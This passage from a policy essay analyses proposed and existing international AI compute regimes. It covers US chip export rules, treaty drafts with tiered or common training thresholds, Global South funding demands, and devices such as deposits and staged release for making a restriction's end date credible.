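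The trade cases are more encouraging, because the United States and the EU did lose privileges they wanted to keep. But a government that lets textile quotas expire gives up only some protection for clothing factories. It might treat the same clause very differently if it believed its security depended on the outcome.

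## AI rules and proposals that put countries in tiers

The United States already decides which countries may buy the best AI chips, citing national security. Its controls are the closest thing in force to a two-tier AI regime, although the countries in the lower tier never agreed to them. Some treaty proposals would instead give chips to any state that passes an inspection, and others would set the same limit for every state. Developing countries have mostly asked for money and technology.

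### American chip controls, old and new

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost none. All other countries, including Poland and Brazil, had national caps on chip purchases for 2025 to 2027.

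The cap used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, has a TPP of 15,824. The cap of 790 million therefore came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

Governments and companies in the middle group could get more chips. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on security and export controls. A company that met American security standards could apply for approved status, which would let it buy up to about 320,000 chips by 2027. Governments and companies could meet these standards by their own efforts, but doing so only raised the limit and did not move a country such as Poland out of the middle group.

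The caps never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that in the meantime it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid.

The replacement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. It restores licence requirements for countries on three older American lists and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites the risk that buyers in these five countries will pass chips on to others. Poland and most of the old middle group are on none of the lists.

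Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company do not need the new licence for the five added countries, although the exporter has to report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company has to apply for. There is a security argument for this difference, because American regulators can supervise American companies more easily, but it also fits the complaint about landlords and tenants.

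Another part of the rule applies to Chinese companies abroad. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so using servers in another country does not avoid it.

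The new rule stays in force until the agency changes it, even though it is called an "interim final rule". In American practice, the term means that an agency puts a rule into force first and collects comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. The other deadlines that Morrison Foerster list apply to licence applications and chips already in transit, and none of them ends the requirement for the five countries.

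Malaysia can act on the reason BIS gives, which is diversion, by inspecting warehouses and prosecuting smugglers. But to get off the list, it would also need to know how much diversion is too much and how to prove that it has stopped. Morrison Foerster's outline of the requirement mentions no such test. The European Union lost its WTO case over tariff preferences partly because its list of favoured countries also lacked clear criteria.

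One government wrote these rules and can drop them when it likes, as it dropped the caps, so the countries under them have very little assurance about what comes next.

### Chips for states that pass a test

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes turning the export controls into a Secure Chips Agreement. Participating states would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that comply with safety and security safeguards. A new International AI Agency would shape the safeguards and help monitor them. A state that failed to comply could improve and ask the suppliers to reassess it.

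Monitoring would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique ID and records every change of owner. Random audits would check the registry. Later chips might also confirm their location. A server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply, and a slow reply would suggest that the chip is farther away than its owner claims. Stockpiling chips would not help a state for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restriction would also be narrow. Belfield and his co-authors estimated elsewhere that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

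This is a proper graduation clause. A state's tier depends on its current conduct, a state can reach the standard by its own efforts, and the supplier states must follow the safeguards too. Belfield accepts that critics may still see an "unfair divide" like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. He expects that rich importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it.

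A bigger problem is who decides whether a country has met the safeguards. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. He also defends the agreement as fairer to China than the current controls, because it offers a way to regain access. These positions are hard to reconcile, because China could meet every safeguard and still need approval from an agency that its rivals run and that it cannot join.

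A state that passed would also remain dependent on its suppliers. One hardware feature Belfield discusses is a component that makes the chip slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews a certificate. This would be an excellent way to enforce safeguards, but it would also give the supplier something very close to the "right of eviction" that Ahmad complained about in Pakistan.

It is also unclear what would happen if the United States failed the test. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes machinery essential to producing them. In principle, they could refuse to supply American companies, but it is hard to imagine them doing so.

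Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. If governments adopted both proposals, a country that met the safeguards would get chips but might still need to be an American ally to join the training. The proposals can reinforce each other, but a treaty could include the chip agreement alone.

### Judging models instead of states

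A treaty could also avoid classifying countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a single compute threshold, above which every developer would have to undergo audits. Government AI safety institutes would test models during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused.

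The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China as members. It would exempt no state and no international laboratory, although several other proposals would create such a laboratory and give it special permission.

Scholefield and colleagues review those proposals too. The proposals' suggested thresholds for regulation run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. In Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. This offers an answer to the apartheid charge, since no country would belong to the upper tier. Whether poorer countries found it convincing would depend on who ran the laboratory and who could use its results. Robert Trager and colleagues would instead have an international organisation certify states, and require certified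 states to restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is unequal in who does the judging, because safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and carry out the tests. In early 2025 the researchers counted such institutes or similar bodies in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no single official institute, although five Chinese institutions did comparable work between them.

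For security reasons, an institute may be able to closely examine only models developed in its own country. Governments would then have to accept one another's results. The American institute would judge American models, while a developer in Kenya might have to wait for a regional institute or a foreign one. The treaty could give all its members a role in choosing the auditors, but the recommendations leave this open.

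They also don't settle what happens when the institutes can't tell whether a model's risk is acceptable. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause development applies when they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Many cases would meet neither standard, because evaluation is an immature science and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The stricter reading would probably stop most frontier development, while the looser one would let most of it continue.

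### The same limits, with two governments in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full draft treaty with the same compute thresholds for every party:

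- Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP is banned.
- Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP is banned.
- Any other training run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.

Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second. To reach the ban, they would need

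10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

A group small enough to avoid monitoring would therefore be too slow to break the ban in any reasonable time.

The leading states would lose the most under these limits. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developers could not legally repeat it, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. This draft would answer most of the apartheid charge if the charge were only about who may train what in future.

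Control is much less equal. An executive council would run the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every new decision, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. They would appoint the agency's head, approve surprise inspections and set the budget, which only council members would fund. They could invite other countries to join their discussions, but not to vote.

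A Brazilian university that wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, well below the banned level, needs an American inspector and a Chinese inspector to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. An American company needs the same two approvals, but one comes from its own government.

Disputes would be even more lopsided. If Brazil suspected the United States of secret training, it would complain to the council, but a finding against the United States would presumably need American consent. The two council members could order Brazil to give up its hardware if the United States suspected it of the same thing. The draft also allows any party to use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. The council would then review whether the attack was justified, and either member could probably block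 a finding against itself.

The common limits also apply only to new training. Companies could keep running older models in monitored facilities, including models far above the new ceiling. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the ceiling. A country that had no such model when the agreement began could not legally train one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protected existing arsenals in much the same way.

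Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for the small council. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and two governments can change the rules faster than 190 can, which matters because a better training method could make a threshold obsolete within a year. The council could also admit more members, and they expect governments to negotiate over who joins. These are good reasons for giving the two powers a large role, but weaker ones for giving everyone else no vote, since the way the two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty still causes resentment.

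### How the MIRI draft could change or end

The agreement would have no end date. A party could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording that closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it would first have to hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, and other states could still use force against it afterwards. Unlike Japan, which ended the naval ratios by leaving, a weak state could not end these limits by withdrawing, and it would be worse off than if it had stayed. Probably no one could impose the same terms on the United States or China.

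Only the council could amend the agreement, and an amendment would take effect once its members reached consensus. Other parties could send recommendations, which the council would not have to adopt. The drafters' commentary says major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the article does not require it. Ordinary members would have less protection than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where an amendment needs a majority of all parties and binds only those that ratify it. Review conferences every three years would be open to everyone but would have no stated power to change anything.

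The draft contains one small sunset clause. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either the United States or China could let it expire.

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest possible conditions for lifting them, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and strong controls on misuse. These conditions appear in the explanatory part of the paper but not in the articles on duration and amendment. No country could meet them alone, because they describe the state of the world's knowledge. The council would decide when that knowledge had changed enough.

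The technical plan does not depend on the unequal council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two senior MIRI figures, has the same thresholds and also unlimited duration. But its 15-member council has ten elected members and five permanent ones, and none has a veto. All parties vote on overall policy and the budget. A training run below the ban threshold can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

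A majority of this council could raise the thresholds, so the elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. Any party could block an amendment to the treaty itself. These rules give smaller states much more say, but they also make the basic ban harder to lift. The United States and China would presumably find this version less attractive, which may be why the later plan has a council of two.

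The table gives the answers to the five questions for each rule and draft.

| Rule or draft | Ends by itself? | Can a state move up by its own efforts? | Who judges? | What do other states receive? | What has happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | no; its caps covered 2025–2027 | it could raise its cap | United States | more chips for better security | never enforced; mostly removed |
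| November 2026 chip rule | no | unclear | United States | nothing | in force |
| Secure Chips Agreement | no end date proposed | yes, by meeting the safeguards | new agency and supplier states | access to chips | proposal |
| Conditional treaty | no end date proposed | no tiers of states | AI safety institutes | nothing specified | proposal |
| MIRI draft | no | only if the council admits it | United States and China | supervised use of AI chips | proposal |
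| Draft with 15-member council | no | yes, by winning election to the council | the council, by majority | supervised use of AI chips | proposal |

### Demands for differentiated duties

The first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had explained beforehand that the Dialogue would be a place to exchange views and would have no power to draft binding treaties. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget.

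Before the meeting, two coalitions of civil-society groups from developing countries called for common but differentiated responsibilities in AI. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) gives their sizes as 45 and 26 organisations. In practice, they asked for global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models that developing countries would control.

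Southern civil society groups used both grounds familiar from the climate talks. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports their argument that the AI industry relies on cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South, which is a claim about harm. They also argued that an unequal world economy holds back developing countries' infrastructure and skills, which is closer to a claim about means. The harm would be difficult to convert into an amount owed, because climate negotiators can at least count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed unit for underpaid work on training data.

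The coalitions also wanted a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations and a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. The moratorium would apply equally to all states, though it would place the greatest burden on the countries that make such systems.

The coalitions apply this principle to money, not to compute limits. It could also support the much more radical demand that the states whose companies train the most powerful systems accept the tightest limits first, on the grounds that they create most of the danger. That would reverse the tiers in a two-tier AI regime.

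One of the seven demands in the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is that leading states "should be mandated" to transfer AI technology, along with training and technical help. Article 66.2 of the WTO's intellectual property agreement is also mandatory, but it has produced few measurable results. The South Centre seems to have learned from this, since it calls for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", though it does not propose an amount of funding. It also wants developing countries to control the data that AI companies collect there and to take part in setting safety standards.

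In a speech in India on 19 February 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries (Digital Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026). The target is $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and related institutions. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, but he did not say that any company or government would have to pay. Industrial countries, by contrast, pay into the Montreal Protocol's fund on a fixed scale.

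Developing countries would also need different things from such a fund. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort them by what they can do and what they want from AI governance:

- development-first countries, such as most members of the African Union;
- rule-balancing countries, such as those of Southeast Asia;
- sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates;
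- externally embedded countries, such as the Pacific island states, which rely heavily on outside rules and support.

Cai and Guan stress that a country can change type and that the scheme describes policies around 2025, "not a permanent identity". They examined about 22 countries and regions and had to estimate some of their capabilities. The scheme is useful for understanding what governments want, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who gets aid, because it puts India and the United Arab Emirates in the same type although the Emirates are many times richer per person.

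Their main financial proposal is a shared fund for AI capacity. The World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and "capable Southern countries" would set it up. The list does not include the United States, and China would presumably count as a capable Southern country only if it chose to. Camelli and de Mooij suggest a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits.

| Proposal | Who made it | What leading AI states would owe | Amount |
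|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated responsibilities for AI | two civil-society coalitions | money for infrastructure; a halt to high-risk uses | none stated |
| Mandatory technology transfer | an organisation of developing countries | technology and training | none stated |
| Global fund on AI | UN secretary-general | nothing compulsory | $3 billion target |
| Shared fund for AI capacity | researchers in Shanghai | nothing compulsory | at least one large computing centre per region |
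| Trust fund or credits | researchers in New York | nothing compulsory | none stated |

No proposal therefore sets both a duty and an amount. The one that names a sum, $3 billion, doesn't require anyone to pay it. That sum is also small compared with what some of the other proposals would cost. Cai and Guan want each region to have a shared centre with at least 10,000 high-end AI chips and cheap access for the least developed countries. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the chips for one centre would cost around $310 million. The $3 billion would buy chips for nine or ten centres, with almost nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

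Such a centre would also be powerful enough to worry people who want compute limits, because ten thousand H100s at half speed would reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for MIRI's proposed ban in a little over two days. Under that draft, a shared centre in Nairobi would need permanent monitoring, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve its larger training runs. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, Kenya would have to pass the safeguards before the chips arrived. If the centre were in Malaysia and not owned by an American company, the supplier would already need a US licence.

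## Making the end date of AI restrictions credible

The American chip rule has no end date, and neither do most proposals for an AI treaty. Drafters could easily add one, but it would help only if the restricted states believed it. Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 bars lower-tier states from training systems with 10^26 FLOP or more until 2032, while a few incumbents keep training larger ones. The incumbents may sincerely intend to lift the restriction in 2032, but by then they will have reasons not to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a government may no longer have an interest in keeping its promise when the time comes.

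### Why the incumbents might not keep to the date

The incumbents would gain a lot from delay, because their companies would face fewer competitors for longer and their armed forces would keep whatever advantage the best systems gave them.

Incumbents would hold most of the evidence on whether lifting the restriction was safe, because the treaty would bar everyone else from building the restricted systems. An incumbent that wanted more time could publish its worrying test results and withhold the reassuring ones. Honest incumbents would have a problem too, since other governments would struggle to tell a sincere warning from an excuse.

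By 2032 the incumbents might also be so far ahead that the ending made little difference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of statistics from a research group that tracks the industry, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over the five years of the invented treaty, that would come to

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 times.

Growth may well slow before then, but even if the incumbents' largest training runs only doubled each year, they would end up 32 times bigger. A newly released state would also need a data centre to train in. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a state that could not start building before its release would not have one until 2034.

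*Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar worry about promises to share the benefits of AI. States that lag behind may expect the leader to break these promises as the gap in power grows. The article proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This might prevent some open violations. But if the treaty has an extension clause, requesting an extension would not breach it, and a treaty-following agent would presumably help draft the request.

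### The price of an unjustified extension

One way to make a promise believable is to make it expensive to break. Suppose that a two-year extension is worth 20 units to the incumbents, and that an outside judge detects an unjustified extension with probability 0.6. Before the treaty starts, the incumbents hand over a deposit, D, which they forfeit if the judge catches them. They keep the benefit of the extension either way. Their expected gain from cheating is

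20 − 0.6 × D.

This is negative only if the deposit D is greater than 20 ÷ 0.6, or about 33.3 units, so 34 would be enough.

The table covers different detection rates. In the last column, the judge can also stop an unjustified extension before the incumbents gain anything from it, so they profit only when they escape detection.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if incumbents keep the gain | Deposit needed if detection stops the extension |
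|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.3 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 180 |

Good inspection and quick reversal can therefore replace much of the deposit. If detection is poor, the deposit becomes implausibly large.

The model leaves out several things that would matter in practice, including the chance that the judge wrongly condemns a justified extension. If this happened to one justified extension in ten, an honest incumbent with 34 units on deposit would expect to lose 3.4 units by warning of a real danger, and a larger deposit would discourage such warnings more.

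The model also treats the value of an extension (20 units) and the detection rate (0.6) as fixed. If AI became ten times more valuable during the treaty, an extension might be worth 200 units, and the deposit would have to exceed 333. The incumbents could lower the detection rate by withholding evidence. And the model assumes that somebody can collect the deposit from some of the strongest states in the world. If an incumbent believed its survival depended on staying ahead, probably no deposit would be large enough.

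### Finke's conditions for lifting a limit

A deposit can punish an unjustified extension only if the treaty defines which extensions are justified. Finke examines which conditions could end a limit on training compute or raise it in steps. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign the agreement under the same limit, while some weaker AI developers remain outside it. No signatory can switch off another's AI development, so the main reason to comply is reputation.

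Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and judges each type by four criteria:

- accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it;
- verifiability: whether everyone can see that the condition holds;
- preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind has a way out;
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

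| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| No relaxation condition | medium | high | low | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A joint global AI project | medium | high | low | low |
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
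| Conditions that a later body specifies | not rated | not rated | high | medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgments. Accuracy counts most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

A fixed end date is poorly matched to the risk, which may be higher or lower than expected when the date arrives. Developers who expect the limit to expire can also spend its last years preparing to expand, and anyone with a stake in whether the limit ends knows when to lobby.

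Some of the other conditions would let incumbents prolong the restriction. If it ends only after a period without AI-related incidents, someone who wants it to continue can cause an incident. If it ends when a global AI project exists, and a particular state has to take part, that state can keep the restriction in place by staying out.

Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high rating for accuracy. It covers both technical safety and society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts might estimate the chance of human extinction over 25 years, or judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output or fully explain its outputs from its inner workings. Governments might also have to publish plans for rapid job losses.

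Such tests are hard to specify. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first trial as its test for lifting a limit, it could have lifted the limit too soon.

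Finke therefore recommends a two-stage agreement. The limit would last five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

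Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could leave in time to stay ahead if an outside state started building one. This is cautious, since the same discussion gives 12 months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale centre, and Epoch AI's estimate is about two years. Four months' notice would also let an incumbent leave a tiered treaty very quickly. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites had longer notice periods.

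In a two-tier treaty, Finke's default would help the lower tier, because the incumbents would need its agreement to extend the limit. But a government that wants the limit gone can reject every draft of the conditions and wait for the five years to run out. To guard against deadlock, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the move to the next phase, but if the incumbents were that group, they would control the exit criterion.

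### How a much stronger United States could bind itself

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use a huge lead in AI to threaten their survival. Without such assurance, a rival might start a war to prevent the lead. Like a promised end date for AI restrictions, this assurance is hard to make credible because it has to bind a government that may later be far more powerful.

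They identify two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, which they call the power shift problem. The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. In their model, a rival holds back from war only if

chance that the United States turns aggressive ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of domination.

If being dominated would be ten times as bad for the rival as war (an invented ratio), a chance of domination above 10% is enough to make it attack, even if it completely trusts the current American government.

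Patell and Guest then compare four kinds of cost that a state can take on to make a promise credible. Money that the state spends immediately, or must spend later whatever it does, proves little, because an aggressive state would spend it too and wait for a chance to break its promise. Public promises are better, since breaking them damages the state's reputation, but a dominant state may not care about its reputation, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. The most promising kind is a cost that a state pays up front and recovers if it keeps its promise, such as a deposit.

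In the model, even an aggressive state keeps its promise if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Likewise, if detection were certain in the first calculation above, D would have to be 20. The deposit works by changing what an aggressive state does. It usually does not reveal whether a state is aggressive, because both kinds of state would pay it to avoid a war.

For the near future, they suggest combining several weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and the use of force. Each incumbent could similarly write a restriction's end date into its own law, so that its legislature would have to vote openly to keep the restriction.

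Their more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that automatically lock or destroy important American assets if the United States strikes first. They compare this penalty to the return of UN sanctions on Iran, although governments still disagree about whether those sanctions lawfully returned. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today. They are more hopeful about partial reassurance, because rivals do not know whether AI can give one country such an advantage or whether the United States would abuse it.

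### Devices for keeping the date

The simplest device is a default under which the restriction ends in 2032 unless a majority of lower-tier states votes to renew it. Incumbents would probably have to share their evidence to win that vote. The textile quotas ended on time under a similar rule. Incumbents could still pressure the voting states, as the United States reportedly did when it linked African countries' trade access to the moratorium on digital duties.

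National export controls could outlast the treaty. If the United States were still refusing chip licences in 2033, a company in Nairobi would be no better off. The incumbents would therefore have to promise, well beyond 2032, not to replace the restriction with controls of their own. Chips could have a similar default built in, with a lock that opens on the end date unless the lower-tier states renew it. This would reverse Belfield's design, in which a chip slows down or stops unless someone keeps renewing its certificate.

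A vote is a poor test of safety, because some governments would vote for expiry whatever the evidence. An independent judge could do better. The WTO secretariat has that role for export subsidies, but it only has to calculate income per head. A judge of AI safety would need its own testers inside the incumbents' laboratories, since otherwise it would see only what the incumbents chose to show it. Neither tier alone should be able to appoint or dismiss its members. The treaty would also need a rule for when the judge cannot decide. It could reasonably extend the restriction once, for a few months, while the judge ran a published set of tests.

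Deposits depend on that judge, and Patell and Guest see three more problems with them. It is unclear how large a deposit should be or when the depositor should get it back, and a dominant state might take it back by force. If the incumbents recovered their deposit in 2032, it would give them no reason to behave in 2033, so the holder would have to keep it until the restricted states were free in practice.

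Computing power avoids part of the problem. The United States could keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise, while the host could seize or destroy them if it did not. But chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. After five years at that rate, the same money would buy

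1.49^5 ≈ 7.3 times as much.

The incumbents could then replace chips that had cost 34 units for less than 5, so they would have to keep adding to the deposit. Choosing a host would also be hard. A lower-tier state would have its own reasons to declare a breach, and an ally of the incumbents might never do so.

Limiting the incumbents in the meantime would reduce what they gain from delay. If the treaty capped their training runs at ten times the lower-tier limit, another two years of delay would be worth less to them because their permitted advantage could not grow beyond that. The Washington Naval Treaty also capped its upper tier.

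Even a complete pause might close the gap between leader and follower more slowly than people expect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The paper finds that a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as it catches up. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If so, a seven-month American pause would not be long enough for China to catch up.

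Restricted states could also ask for benefits in advance. If an incumbent provides computing time at the start of each year, a lower-tier state has received something even if the incumbent later breaks its word. Advance benefits are little evidence of whether the incumbent will keep to the end date, since one that planned to ignore it would provide them too. But they can make the date more useful. A state that could build a data centre in 2030, and use it for permitted work at first, would be ready to train larger systems in 2032.

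Staged release would replace the single end date with several increases in the lower-tier cap. An incumbent that meant to cheat would then have to block an early increase, while the others could still respond, or let it happen. It also makes the deposit more affordable. If five increases replaced the single date and delaying each one was worth 4 units, the deposit would have to exceed only

4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.7 units,

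provided that the incumbents had to replace it every time they forfeited it. The increases would have to be large enough to matter, unlike the early stages of the textile agreement. They would also produce some evidence about safety, because the judge could see what states did with each increase before the next.

### If the restriction expires when the danger is greatest

All these devices make it more likely that a restriction will end on time, which is bad if AI has become more dangerous by then. Nobody in 2027 can know what a system trained in 2032 will be able to do. If capabilities keep growing, each year may be more dangerous than the last, so the end date could well fall in the most dangerous year so far.

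A short lapse might also be impossible to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One is the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developers never release it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Models are also easy to copy, so a government that deleted such a model might be unable to prove to others that no copies remained.

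Barnett works for MIRI, and many people doubt that AI will become so dangerous. But for anyone who takes that possibility seriously, this is a strong argument against letting the limit lapse for everyone. When the American and European governments found the end of textile quotas too abrupt, they could limit Chinese exports again within months.

One reply is that only the difference between the tiers should expire in 2032, leaving every state under the 10^26 cap until the parties agree to raise it for all. This would considerably improve the incumbents' incentives. Under an ordinary restriction, an incumbent gains from making AI look dangerous, because that justifies an extension. Under a common cap, it can train larger systems again only by convincing the others that doing so is safe, so it has a reason to share its evidence. It would also have a reason to exaggerate how safe AI is, so the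 judge would have to watch for that instead.

The incumbents may refuse to accept the cap when the end date arrives. The United States refused a common upper limit for navies in 1936, and an AI leader might prefer to withdraw from the treaty. Staying above the cap could be worth far more than the 20 units in the model, in which case a deposit of 34 would not prevent withdrawal. Holding the incumbents close to the common cap from the start would help most, because they would have less to give up. They would still have the larger models they had already trained, as under the MIRI draft, unless the treaty required them to retire those models or share access to them.

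The cap also has to keep restricting the same capabilities as the compute needed to train them falls. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, but a training cap depends on the compute needed to train one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this compute falls about tenfold a year for the same capability, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. The table applies these training rates to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train at the start of the treaty.

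| Yearly fall in training compute | Needed after five years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | about 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10^21 FLOP |
| 50-fold | about 3 × 10^17 FLOP |

At the middle rate, sixteen H100 chips running at half speed could do in about a day and a half what had once required the largest run the cap allowed. A cap that stays at 10^26 FLOP therefore permits more capable systems every year. Progress might be slower under a cap, because some past gains seem to depend on training at larger scale. Even so, the parties would probably have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep the same systems out of reach.

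Scher and colleagues set a low compute threshold for their ban on large training runs, partly to leave a buffer against this kind of progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise a threshold quickly, for example when a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. In a two-tier treaty, incumbents could use that power to tighten the lower tier's limit without tightening their own, so any reduction should apply to every state on the same day.

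A lower number would still not catch everything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which uses no extra training compute. They can also adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used to train it, and the incumbents would have the best models to adapt.
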